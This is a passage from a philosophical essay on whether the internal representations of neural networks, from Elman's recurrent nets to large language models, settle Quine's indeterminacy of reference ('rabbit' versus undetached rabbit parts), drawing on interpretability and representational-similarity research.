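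But the mirror constraint can't separate cats from 99% cat parts. As Calvo Garzon points out, the 99% scheme changes what the axiom for "gavagai" assigns to the word but derives the meaning of "white gavagai" in the same way. Both theories predict the same effects from damage to the state for "gavagai". The same is true of the reading on which "cat" refers to all of a living cat except its heart. Evans's test can show how many states a speaker uses and how they combine, but not what those states refer to.

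### Simplicity by default

Wright (1997), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation*, used Quine's own view to argue against him. A physicist who chooses the simpler of two theories may be wrong, because the world may be complicated. But Quine held that there are no facts about meaning behind a translation, so choosing the simpler translation can't be a mistake of that kind. Wright argued that a translation can then be true only in the sense of being the best theory. So if a simpler translation fits the evidence, the more complicated ones are false.

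Calvo Garzon replied that Wright's argument undermines its own assumption that there are no robust facts about meaning. If the simplest translation is true, anyone who prefers another one is making a mistake, so disagreement about translation always involves a mistake. In Wright's wider philosophy, such a guarantee is an important sign that a subject deals with robust facts. Comedy seems to lack this guarantee, because two people can disagree about whether Buster Keaton is funnier than Charlie Chaplin without either being wrong.

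Wright allowed exceptions. If a group of friends had identical senses of humour, their disagreements about comedy might always come from a mistake about something else, such as what happened in the film, but this would not make comedy more objective. Calvo Garzon found nothing similar in translation. We might still doubt his reply, since "always prefer the simplest translation" could be a convention, and breaking a convention is a mistake only by the convention's own standards. But then calling a translation true would only mean that the convention recommends it, and Quine could agree that "rabbit" is the true translation in that sense. The 99% scheme also has axioms as short as the standard ones, so the argument from simplicity has little force against it.

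### The concept of a part

Wright's other argument does apply to the 99% scheme, because it concerns the concepts in a theory rather than the number of rules. In Calvo Garzon's reconstruction, it has four steps:

1. The basic rules of a theory, which give the reference of single words, should match the concepts that speakers have.
2. To have the concept of an undetached rabbit part, a speaker needs the concept of the rabbit it belongs to.
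3. To have the concept of a rabbit, a speaker doesn't need the concept of an undetached rabbit part.
4. A theory should not credit speakers with more concepts than it needs to explain what they do.

It follows that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. This form of the last step is Calvo Garzon's. Wright's own version concerned concepts that speakers have but can't express in their language, and Wright told Calvo Garzon that it was unclear how this version would produce the intended result.

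The argument has to be about the basic rules, because over a whole language speakers have the same concepts under both theories. An English speaker can say "99% undetached rabbit part", so the speaker must have that concept even under the standard theory. The rival theory translates the phrase as "99% undetached part of a 99% undetached rabbit part", which the speaker could also say, and so on without end. Wright objects that the rival theory assigns a complicated concept to the simple word "gavagai".

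### Rabbits inside rabbit parts

Calvo Garzon argued that whether one concept requires another depends on how the brain builds thoughts. Jerry Fodor held that we think in a language of thought, whose symbols are classical constituents. These keep the same form and meaning wherever they occur, so the "P" in the thought "P and Q" is the same symbol as the "P" in the thought "P". This explains how a thinker can infer "P" from "P and Q". Fodor and Brian McLaughlin's definition requires a classical constituent to be present whenever the larger expression is. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn expected the parts of a thought to correspond to physical structures in the brain.

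If they are right, the thought of a 99% rabbit part includes the symbol for a rabbit, so nobody can have that thought without using that symbol. Calvo Garzon accepted that Wright's argument would then succeed.

He may have conceded too much. "99% rabbit part" is a phrase in the translator's language, and the speaker might have a single symbol, with no constituents, that refers to the same things. A chemist's description of water mentions hydrogen, but people referred to water long before anyone had the concept of hydrogen. Wright could answer that undetached rabbit parts are different, because nobody could think of them without thinking of rabbits. That may be true, but it is a claim about what having a concept requires, and classical constituents alone don't establish it.

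### Elman's network

Calvo Garzon's defence of Quine relied on a different picture of the brain, taken from a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1992. The network reads a sentence one word at a time. It has hidden units between its input and output, and their activations after each word are fed back in with the next word. This gives the network a short-term memory.

Elman trained the network on 10,000 sentences that he generated from 8 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. He represented each item with a randomly assigned string of 26 binary digits, so nothing in the input marked "boy" and "boys" as related, or "chase" as a verb. The network had to predict the next word. Several words are often possible, so Elman compared the network's outputs on new sentences with the probability of each word, and found a root mean squared error of 0.177.

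Two of the new sentences were "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The main verb has to agree with the first word, though three words come between them. The network handled this correctly. To find out how, Elman recorded the activations of the main layer of 70 hidden units after each word, which gave a point in a 70-dimensional space. He then used principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. While the network read the words between the subject and its verb, position along the second direction showed whether the main subject was singular or plural.

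Because of the memory, a word also produces different activations in different sentences. The activations for "boy" as a subject and "boy" as an object are similar but not identical. William Ramsey concluded in 1992 that a network like this has a cluster of representations of a boy, each tied to a particular role, instead of one that it uses everywhere.

Calvo Garzon imagined feeding such a network the phrases "white rabbit" and "white 99% undetached rabbit part". The word "rabbit" would produce a different state in each phrase, so the network's representation of the second phrase would not contain the representation of a rabbit from the first. Because neither concept would include the other, Wright could not say that the rival theory adds concepts to the standard one. Nobody trained a network on these phrases. Calvo Garzon's conclusion defends Quine if human brains represent words in the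 way he thought Elman's network did.

### What different states can share

One reply is that all the states for "rabbit" form a group, and the group is the concept. Elman found such groups in 1990 in a network with 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words. The network produced 27,454 activation patterns, which clustered by word. The words clustered into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into living and non-living things.

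Calvo Garzon objected that grouping discards detail. He cited experiments from 1988 in which David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland trained networks to predict letters in strings that followed a simple grammar. With three hidden units, the activations grouped neatly by the state the grammar was in. With 15, they also carried information about how the string had reached that state, which the network did not need to make its predictions. He also argued that a group is only a researcher's summary, and that only the particular state the network is in at a given time has effects.

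But two states can be different and still have something in common. Take a toy network with two hidden units:

| Word and role | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "boy" as subject | 4 | 1 |
| "boy" as object | 4 | −1 |
| "girl" as subject | −4 | 1 |
| "girl" as object | −4 | −1 |

All four states are different, but unit 1 has the same activation for "boy" in both roles. This activation is part of each "boy" state, and a later layer could respond to it while ignoring unit 2. In a larger network, the common part could be activity along a direction that involves many units.

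Large language models seem to have such common parts. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a single direction that is active in many contexts. Steering this feature changed what Claude wrote, so it was more than a researcher's summary of many states.

Evans had another reason to expect a common state for each concept. Under the generality constraint, which he proposed in 1982, anyone who can think that *a* is *F*, and has the concept of being *G*, must also be able to think that *a* is *G*. Calvo Garzon answered with a later network of Elman's, which predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to", although "boy" had never been the object of a verb in its training sentences. The network had learned that "boy" behaves like "girl", "man" and "woman" in other positions. Calvo Garzon took this to show that a network can extend a word to a new role without explicit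 rules or classical constituents. It can, but the states for "boy" in different roles may still have shared a part, and a shared part would help to explain the network's success.

### The DISCOVER study

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how far the internal states of networks follow a symbolic pattern. They used a scheme that Paul Smolensky, one of the authors, had proposed in 1990 for storing symbols as lists of numbers. The scheme gives each item, or filler, a list *f*, and each position, or role, a list *r*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is a filler in the role of subject. To combine the two, we multiply every number in *f* by every number in *r*, which gives a table written *f* ⊗ *r*. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives a representation of the whole sentence:

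*E* = *W*(*f₁* ⊗ *r₁* + *f₂* ⊗ *r₂* + …) + *b*

Here *W* and *b* turn the combined table into a list of the right length for the network.

Suppose the filler "cat" is (1, 2), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). The results, with each table written as a row, are:

| Word and role | 1 × first | 1 × second | 2 × first | 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" as subject | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
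| "cat" as object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These two patterns come from the same filler, and a simple calculation can recover (1, 2) from either of them if we know the role, even though the whole patterns are at right angles and so look unrelated. A word can therefore have a different state in each context without having an unrelated representation for each.

Calvo Garzon had allowed for something similar. Like Tim van Gelder, he held that a network can combine concepts if there is a reliable way to build a complex representation from its constituents and to recover them, even if the result contains no copy of them. He used this to show that networks could do without classical constituents, but Wright may not need them either. If a network always builds "99% rabbit part" partly from "rabbit", and depends on this when it uses the phrase, it is reasonable to say that "99% rabbit part" involves "rabbit".

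The researchers' method, DISCOVER, works in three steps:

1. They propose a set of fillers and roles for the inputs.
2. They train the values of *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* so that the formula reproduces the network's own activations as closely as possible.
3. They replace the network's activations with the formula's results and check whether the right answers still come out.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every type of network and task. A version of the formula that ignored order did badly. They also applied the method to seven language models, where it reproduced much of the information that the models store at a full stop about the preceding sentence or list.

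The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. They also edited sentences within the model. When they subtracted "polite" in its role as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

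These results alone don't refute Ramsey's account, since a network could store "cat as subject" and "cat as object" as two separate items that happen to fit the formula. To check this, the researchers left out certain pairs when they trained the formula, such as C in third place in the letter experiments. If "C in third place" were a separate item, C's other positions would not help predict how the network represents it there. With *n* unfamiliar pairs in a list, the best strategy would be to guess which letter goes in which gap, which would be right one time in *n*!, or one in six for three pairs. The formula did much better than this for all the networks except the standard Transformer trained to interleave letters, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

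The researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the network's training. The test therefore shows that the network's states for familiar combinations share a structure. It doesn't show that the network could handle new combinations, and McCoy and colleagues note that networks often handle these badly.

The study makes it likely that "rabbit" contributes the same filler to "white 99% undetached rabbit part" as to "white rabbit". However, nobody has run the method on the longer phrase, and the study covers short, controlled tasks with roles that the researchers chose. If "rabbit" does contribute the same filler to both, current language models do not fit the picture that Calvo Garzon's reply to Wright depends on.

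They don't quite fit Fodor's picture either. McCoy and colleagues think networks are only approximately symbolic, partly because of an odd result with full stops. McCoy's team trained a separate model to reconstruct complex sentences from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and it got 71% exactly right. When given the formula's version of the same activations, it got 96% right, although it had never trained on that version. The team infers that the network contains a noisy version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. The noise matters to anyone who thinks thought requires exact symbols, but Wright's argument depends only on the complicated concept regularly involving the simple one.

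### What does the shared filler refer to?

So Wright may regain the premise that the representation of "99% cat part" involves the representation of "cat". But this concerns the whole phrase, and we want to know what the simple word or feature refers to. If the cat filler has no components for "part" or "99%", that is good evidence that the model does not think of cats under a complicated description. The rival can accept this, and say that a simple filler refers to 99% cat parts. The two readings then go as follows:

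| Representation | Standard reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | cats | 99% cat parts |
| "99% cat part" | 99% parts of cats | 99% parts of 99% cat parts |

Calvo Garzon gave the rival reading of the phrase when he translated English into English. Like the standard reading, it uses the same filler for "cat" in both rows, and the formula, its accuracy and the effects of every edit are the same under both readings. The dispute about constituents therefore matters less than Calvo Garzon thought. His 99% scheme would still be possible even if the brain had perfect classical symbols, so he did not need Elman's network to defend it.

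To exclude it, Wright also needs the principle that a simple representation refers to something we can describe simply. But the simplicity of a description depends on the words available. Suppose a language has a basic word, "ct", for a 99% cat part, and no basic word for a cat. Its speakers could describe a cat as the whole that overlapping cts make up, and they would find our concept the complicated one. Most people would agree that "cat" is a better basic word than "ct", but the reason would have to be something about cats, not the length of a description.

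### Parts before wholes

Many image networks detect parts before wholes, which seems to raise a different problem for Wright. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a car detector back to earlier detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, in the same work that described a neuron for both cats and cars. Suppose a cat detector draws on detectors for ears, whiskers and tails in the same way, and that activity flows only forwards. Ablating the cat detector would leave the ear detector unchanged, but ablating the ear detector could weaken the cat detector. The network's detector for the whole would then depend on its detectors for the parts, whereas Wright holds that the concept of the part depends on the concept of the whole.

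The two claims are compatible. An ear detector can respond to an ear on a toy or an ear-shaped patch of pixels, so it doesn't need information about whether there is a cat. A detector for *undetached* cat parts would need that information, but it could be the same as the cat detector, so the rival reading doesn't require the network to contain anything extra. Wright's order of dependence comes from how we define an undetached cat part, and the network need not process information in that order.

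Wright's argument is most appealing against the reading on which the cat feature refers to all of a living cat except its heart. An image network that has seen only the outsides of cats may have no feature for hearts, so it seems extravagant to mention hearts when describing what it represents. But on the standard reading the feature refers to the whole cat, including its heart, and the network has no information that supports either including the heart or leaving it out.

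## Does the geometry of a network's representations fix what they refer to?

The arguments so far have examined the cat feature on its own or in phrases such as "white cat". But a network that represents cats also represents dogs, sofas and thousands of other things, and its activations for cats are usually closer to those for dogs than to those for sofas. If a representation gets its content from its place in this arrangement, a rival reading of the cat feature would also have to fit the whole arrangement.

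### Churchland's state-space semantics

In 1986, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a point in a network's activation space, and that two concepts have similar meanings if their points are close together. This view, known as state-space semantics, needs a way to match one person's concepts with another's while preserving their meanings. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) called finding such a match a perennial problem in the philosophy of language.

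Positions in different networks are hard to compare. If a layer has three units in one network and five in another, a position is a list of three numbers in the first and five in the second. Even if both layers have three units, the networks probably started from different random weights, so unit 1 may have a different function in each.

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) restate an objection they first raised in 1992. State-space semantics defines similarity only for concepts located on the same dimensions, and people's dimensions depend on what they believe. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the second person lacks, and the theory gives no way to tell whether their two concepts are still similar. Two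 people with identical networks would share all their concepts, but no two people's networks are identical, so it seems that no two people would ever share a concept.

Churchland replied in 1998 that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content, and on its causal links to stable features of the environment. On this view, the number of dimensions doesn't matter, just as two maps with different grids can agree about the distances between towns.

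### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. Show the same set of stimuli to both networks and record the activations for each stimulus.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of points. For *m* stimuli, this gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

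Rotating, shifting or reflecting all the points in a network doesn't change the distances between them. Stretching the whole space multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't affect the correlation.

Calvo Garzon reproduces a small example of theirs. Two networks represent three unspecified things, A, B and C. One network has a single hidden unit and places them at 0, 50 and 100. The other has two hidden units and places them at (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). In the two-unit network, the distance from A to B is √(30² + 30²), or about 42, and from B to C it is √(50² + 30²), or about 58.

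| Distance | One-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 42 |
| A to C | 100 | 80 |
| B to C | 50 | 58 |

To get the correlation, we subtract each column's average from its entries. This gives −16.7, 33.3 and −16.7 for the one-unit network, and −18, 20 and −2 for the two-unit network. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives about 1,000. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, √(1,667 × 728), or about 1,102, gives 0.91. This is close to the maximum of 1, so the two networks arrange A, B and C in similar ways.

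Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the samples to different networks in four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the formats were based on the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths. The fourth just numbered the samples in order of colour, so the numbers carried some information about colour. All these networks had three hidden units. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same format, and above 0.8 between networks that used different wavelength formats. Correlations with the networks that received only numbers were somewhat lower.

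In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both the wavelength format and the numbered format. The hidden layers were not just copying the inputs, since their correlations with the inputs averaged only 0.232 and 0.333 for the two formats. But the correlation between networks that used different formats was only about 0.3, which the researchers thought was probably because they had trained the networks less than before.

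The high correlations count against the claim that we can't compare networks of different sizes. The low correlation is a problem for Churchland, because these networks had learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours. If geometry determines content, then either the networks had quite different concepts of colour, or their concepts would have converged with more training. A critic could say instead that the networks all represented the same colours but arranged them differently.

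Fodor and Lepore replied that the measure compares unit activity rather than meaning. Each dimension of an activation space is the activity of one unit, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties, such as how hard or heavy something is. Two brains could be in similar states without those states having similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had given no argument for connecting the two similarities. The example with A, B and C supports them, because the correlation would still be 0.91 if these represented cold, warm and hot water in one network and small, medium and large boxes in the other.

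They also questioned why Churchland needed geometry at all, since he had come to rely on causal links with the world to give the dimensions their content. If a causal link can make one representation stand for red, they asked, why can't another causal link make a representation stand for dogs, regardless of its position? Churchland could answer that causes fix the content of a few representations and geometry fixes the rest. Whether this would work depends on how much content geometry can fix without causes.

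### Taking the labels away

Laakso and Cottrell assumed that they could label each point with the stimulus that produced it. They had to know which point was which to compare the distance from A to B in one network with the distance from A to B in the other. To work out what the points represent from their geometry, we have to start without the labels.

If we swap the labels of A and C in the one-unit network, A is at 100 and C is at 0, but the distance from A to B is still 50, from A to C still 100, and from B to C still 50. A rearrangement that leaves every relation unchanged is called an automorphism. Because this network has one, we can't tell from its distances which end of the line is A.

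We also can't find out by comparing it with the two-unit network. There are six ways to match the points of one network with the points of the other, and they give only three different correlations:

| Point of the two-unit network matched with B | Correlation |
|---|---|
| B | 0.91 |
| A | −0.09 |
| C | −0.82 |

Swapping the ends of the line doesn't change the correlation, so each correlation applies to two matches. The geometry correctly picks out B as the middle point, but pairing A with A fits it no better than pairing A with C.

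This tie arises because there are so few points in such a regular arrangement. The two-unit network has three different distances, so no swap leaves all of them unchanged. If a third network arranged A, B and C in the same triangle, the two triangles would match exactly in only one way. A real network has thousands of points, which are unlikely to form a perfectly symmetrical pattern. So geometry may well show which point in one network corresponds to which point in another.

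Even if a network has no automorphisms, a proxy function can change what its representations refer to without changing their geometry. An automorphism swaps points within the network, whereas a proxy function leaves the points where they are and reassigns what they refer to. Suppose that on the standard reading A refers to cats, B to dogs and C to sofas. If we reinterpret them as referring to cherries, trees and mountains respectively, every distance stays the same, because the distances are between activations, not between the things they refer to.

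Churchland's supporters can add that the arrangement in the network has to resemble an arrangement in the world. Townsend (2023) describes theories of this kind, in which relations between representations correspond to the structure of what they represent. Cats are more like dogs than like sofas, and the points for cats and dogs are closer together, so the standard reading fits. Cherries, trees and mountains don't resemble one another in the same pattern, so the requirement seems to exclude a reading on which the points refer to them. But someone could define an artificial relation that holds between them in the right pattern, a point the mathematician Max Newman made against Bertrand Russell in 1928. To exclude this, we have to explain why ordinary resemblance matters and the artificial relation doesn't.

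Even if we accept ordinary resemblance, it counts against only some of Quine's rival interpretations. It counts against small parts, because a cat's ear is in many ways more like a dog's ear than like a cat's tail. If the cat feature refers to small cat parts and the dog feature to small dog parts, their referents don't form two neat groups. But 99% of a cat resembles 99% of a dog about as much as a whole cat resembles a whole dog. The same is true of time-slices of cats and dogs, and of cats and dogs without their hearts. A network's geometry could favour whole animals over these alternatives only if it matched the resemblances between whole animals very precisely, and even networks that classify the same things don't match one another that precisely.

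### Kinks and elbows

Churchland thought a geometric test would work better with sentences. In a network like Elman's, each word of a sentence produces a new point in activation space, so the sentence traces a path. Churchland proposed that two networks have the same conceptual organisation if we can rotate, shift or reflect all the paths in one so that they coincide with the corresponding paths in the other. Paths correspond if the same sensory inputs produce them. He told Calvo Garzon that a critic could use this test against Quine, because the paths for "rabbit" sentences should match those in a native speaker's network, while the paths for the rival translation should not.

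Calvo Garzon answered with a thought experiment about four networks, each trained on a different set of sentences:

| Network | When there is a white rabbit | When there is a white cat |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Blanco gavagai | Blanco gato |
| Standard | There is a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
| Hybrid | There is an undetached part of a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
| 99% | There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part | There is a white 99% undetached cat part |

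The hybrid network gives rabbits special treatment, following Hookway's method. "White" relates to the rabbit phrase differently than it does to "cat", whereas "blanco" relates to "gavagai" the same way it does to "gato". Calvo Garzon therefore expected that the hybrid network's paths would not match the native network's. In the 99% network, as in the standard one, "white" relates to the terms for both animals in the same way. He concluded that the 99% and standard networks should match the native network equally well, so the test would not favour rabbits over 99% rabbit parts.

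Churchland agreed that the broad pattern of the paths would be the same, but expected the 99% network's paths to have additional "kinks" and "elbows" that a detailed analysis might reveal, because that network would have to learn about percentages, parts and wholes, and attached and detached things. The standard network needs none of this for these sentences. Calvo Garzon presents this as Churchland's preliminary reaction.

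He replied that the difference would disappear once the networks learned a whole language. English speakers can also say "99% undetached rabbit part", so the standard network would have to learn these words too. Both networks would then have the same vocabulary, and he conjectured that we could not tell them apart by looking for extra kinks.

Churchland has the stronger argument about the networks. "There is a white rabbit" has five words and the 99% sentence has eight, so the 99% network goes through three more states to report the same scene. The networks would still differ if they had the same vocabulary, because "undetached" would be rare in the standard network's training text and one of the most common words in the other's. A network that learns to predict words is sensitive to how common they are, so the difference should be easy to detect.

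However, extra states alone can't show that a translation is wrong. "Blanco gavagai" has two words, so the standard network's paths also differ in number of points from the native network's. Churchland would need to allow for harmless differences in wording without also allowing for the three extra words in the 99% sentences. Since those words occur in both the rabbit sentence and the cat sentence, they might add a similar detour to each path and leave the contrast between the paths intact. We would have to train the networks to find out. Calvo Garzon hoped to do this, but offered the example only as a thought experiment.

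Quine has a simpler defence that doesn't need the 99% network. As with the shared filler for "cat", we can read the native network's own state for "gavagai" as referring either to rabbits or to 99% rabbit parts. Both readings apply to the same network with the same paths, so there are no kinks to tell them apart. Churchland's test might show that "rabbit" is a better translation than "99% undetached rabbit part" because its role in English is more similar to the role of "gavagai" in the native language. We could accept this translation and still ask what "rabbit" and "gavagai" refer to.

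### Matching large models without a dictionary

The networks in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments were tiny, and all of them learned from the same colour samples. Calvo Garzon objected that people learn from different experiences. He compared a dog breeder with someone who has met only a few dogs but can recognise one just as well. He also imagined teaching networks to add pairs of numbers between 0 and 0.5. One network might learn from five well-spread examples, and another from fourteen examples whose sums are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. He expected such networks to arrange their representations differently, even if they all learned to add.

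In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared how different models represent the same collection of items. For each item, they listed its nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and measured how much the lists overlapped. More capable vision models tended to be more alike. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that were better at predicting text were also more like the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggested that models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The overlap between language and vision models was still small, with a top score of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

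This comparison also depends on labels, because the researchers knew which caption went with which picture. But Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a 2017 study in which Guillaume Lample and colleagues aligned the word representations of different languages well enough to translate between them, without using data on which words had the same meaning.

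Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar for whole texts in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is the list of numbers that a model produces for a text, and two models produce completely different lists for the same text. The researchers had embeddings from two models, but no text for which they had both. They trained a converter between the two spaces to produce embeddings that were hard to distinguish from the other model's real ones, to return roughly the original when an embedding was converted there and back, and to preserve the relations between embeddings. In the best cases, a converted embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the one that the other model produced for that text, where 1 means the same direction. The method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

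The models had different designs and training data, so this result counts against Calvo Garzon's prediction, at least for models that learn from very large amounts of text. It also shows that symmetry need not be a problem in practice. If the embeddings had a symmetry like that of A and C, the converter could have met all its requirements while matching many texts with the wrong counterparts.

Even if the representations of two models can be matched in only one way, the match doesn't determine which objects they refer to. Two maps of the same island might show the towns as unnamed dots. If the dots form an irregular pattern, there is only one way to lay one map over the other, so we can tell which dots correspond but not which town any dot represents. A third map with names would help, but only because its maker already knew which town was which. Similarly, matching an unfamiliar model's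 embeddings with those of a familiar one lets us label them in English. But if "cat" in the familiar model could refer to 99% cat parts, so could its counterpart in the unfamiliar one.

The most plausible explanation for why the models match so well is that people wrote both sets of training texts about the same world, so the texts contain much the same patterns. This makes it unlikely that one model's state is about cats and its counterpart in the other model is about cherries. It doesn't help determine whether a state is about cats or cat parts, since a text about one is normally consistent with the presence of the other.

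Similarity measures also have more ordinary limitations. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparing patterns of distances can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. Suppose one network recognises animals by shape and another by the texture of their fur. If animals with similar shapes also have similar fur in the test photographs, the distances between representations in one network could correlate strongly with those in the other. Photographs that separate shape from texture would help to distinguish the two networks, but there is no agreed measure to settle such cases. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticises the field for having many competing measures but no answer to what makes two neural systems alike.

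### Can relations determine reference?

Piantadosi and Hill make a stronger claim for relations. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts, and that having the right relations lets a thinker determine what the word refers to. Their example is a postage stamp. Nobody has thought of every possible kind of stamp, but if a country issued glass stamps, people who know that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered could recognise a glass stamp when they saw it used.

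The stamp example works because the other words already have referents. If we know what "letter", "payment" and "delivery" refer to, we can look for the thing that plays the right role among them. If "stamp" and these three words are all open to reinterpretation, a proxy function can change their referents together and preserve every relation between them. The example therefore shows how a few fixed referents can help fix others, but not how relations could fix all of them at once.

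The evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite is consistent with this picture. A model trained only on text can recover much of the geometry of colours, and Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found in 2021 that language models could align their concepts with real examples after receiving only a few. The compass shows why a few examples can help so much. A model might encode that east is a quarter turn clockwise from north, south from east, and west from south. Turning all four labels by 90 degrees leaves these relations unchanged, so they don't determine which way is north, but one example of north fixes all four directions.

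An example can do this because we have already limited the options to the four directions. Showing the model a cat would likewise help it tell "cat" from "dog", if both words refer to whole animals. But seeing a cat would not help it distinguish whole cats from undetached cat parts or time-slices of cats, for the same reason that pointing did not help Quine's linguist.

### Identifying digits from connections alone

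In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) reported an experiment that seems to infer a network's content directly from its structure. Lässig asked whether we can tell what a neuron represents from its relations to other neurons, without recording its activity or knowing its position in the network.

The experiment used networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and each output neuron had 50 incoming weights. Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of output neurons, which gave a table, *G*, of ten rows and ten columns. Averaging the tables of five networks, whose neurons were in a known order, gave a reference table. Lässig then took a test network, shuffled its output neurons, and looked for the order *σ* that made its table as close as possible to the reference,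 by minimising

*D*(*σ*) = √( Σ (*G*ref(*i*, *j*) − *G*test(*σ*(*i*), *σ*(*j*)))² ),

where the sum covers every pair of positions *i* and *j*. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, and the search tried all of them for each of ten test networks.

| Training of the networks | Output neurons correctly identified |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% |
| Standard | 38% |
| None | 12% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Dropout randomly switches off some units during training, here 20% of those in the hidden layers, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Networks with and without dropout recognised digits almost equally well. The correct order was only slightly closer to the reference than many wrong orders in the standard networks, but clearly closer in the dropout networks.

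Lässig also tried the method on smaller groups of output neurons. With only two, it did no better than chance, because the single similarity between them is the same in either order. This is the problem of A and C again. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons. The method also worked well between networks with different numbers and sizes of hidden layers. Networks tended to be easier to decode when the relations between their output neurons were more similar, as measured by the kind of nearest-neighbour comparison that Huh and colleagues had used.

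The result is strong evidence that dropout networks for this task develop a stable arrangement with no troublesome symmetries. But the digit labels come from the five reference networks. Suppose someone had mislabelled the neurons in those networks, calling the neuron for 0 "9", the neuron for 1 "8", and so on. The search would still find the same order for each test network, but it would give every neuron the wrong digit, and no one could detect the mistake from the table of similarities.

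Lässig considers the objection that the method relies on an external decoder, like the software that reads a string of bits as a picture or as music. Lässig replies that the method discovers structure already in the networks, whereas a file format is an arbitrary convention. The reply is right about the match between networks, but connecting a position in that structure to the digit 7 still depends on somebody's labels.

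Instead of using labelled networks, we could build the reference table from similarities between images of the digits, such as the resemblance between a handwritten 4 and a 9, and match the output neurons to that. If this worked, it would connect the network to things outside it. But it would assume, as theories that appeal to resemblance do, that the relations between neurons should mirror the visual similarities we chose to measure. It would also still not determine whether a neuron refers to a handwritten 7 or to 99% of one.

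Lässig defines ambiguity as how uncertain we are about the interpretation once we know the structure, which lets us quantify what remains. With ten equally likely digits, we start with log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and perfect identification reduces this to zero. Lässig notes that this figure depends on background assumptions, including what kind of task the network performs. If we add one coincident rival for each digit, such as 99% of its ink, and treat all 20 candidates as equally likely, we start with log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The structure still removes only 3.3 bits, because each digit and its rival fit equally well. One bit is left, and the score for the reduction in ambiguity falls from a perfect 1 to 0.77.

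The structure can also leave open contents other than coincident rivals. In another experiment, Lässig shuffled the input neurons, each of which receives one pixel of the image, and trained a decoder to predict how far each pixel was from the centre. Its predictions explained up to 84% of the variation in distance. But a pixel on the left is as far from the centre as its mirror image on the right, so the experiment doesn't test whether the structure distinguishes left from right.

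There is a reason to think that the geometry of a network's representations can't fix what they refer to. Suppose one network is trained on images of digits and a second on their mirror images. The second starts with the same weights as the first, except that each pixel's weights are moved to the pixel in the mirrored position. Every training step will then be the same apart from this swap. If we reorder the input neurons, the two networks are identical, but a neuron that receives the left edge of the image in one receives the right edge in the other. To find out which edge a neuron receives, we have to trace its input back to the camera.

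## Is there a fact about which features a network has?

Tracing a neuron's input back to a camera helps only if the neuron is the right thing to trace. So far we have taken the cat feature as given and asked what it refers to. But a researcher had to pick it out from many neurons, directions and dictionary elements, and another researcher might have divided the same network differently. If nothing about the network makes one division correct, it may not have a single cat feature whose reference we can ask about.

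### The same activations in two bases

Suppose a layer of a network passes on two numbers. The first, *a₁*, is high for photographs of cats, and the second, *a₂*, is high for photographs of dogs. The network's score for the answer "cat" is 3*a₁* − *a₂*. We can describe the same states with two other numbers:

*b₁* = *a₁* + *a₂* and *b₂* = *a₁* − *a₂*

Here *b₁* is high for pets of either kind, and *b₂* shows whether the pet is a cat rather than a dog. The score for "cat" is now *b₁* + 2*b₂*.

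| Photograph | *a₁* | *a₂* | *b₁* | *b₂* | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
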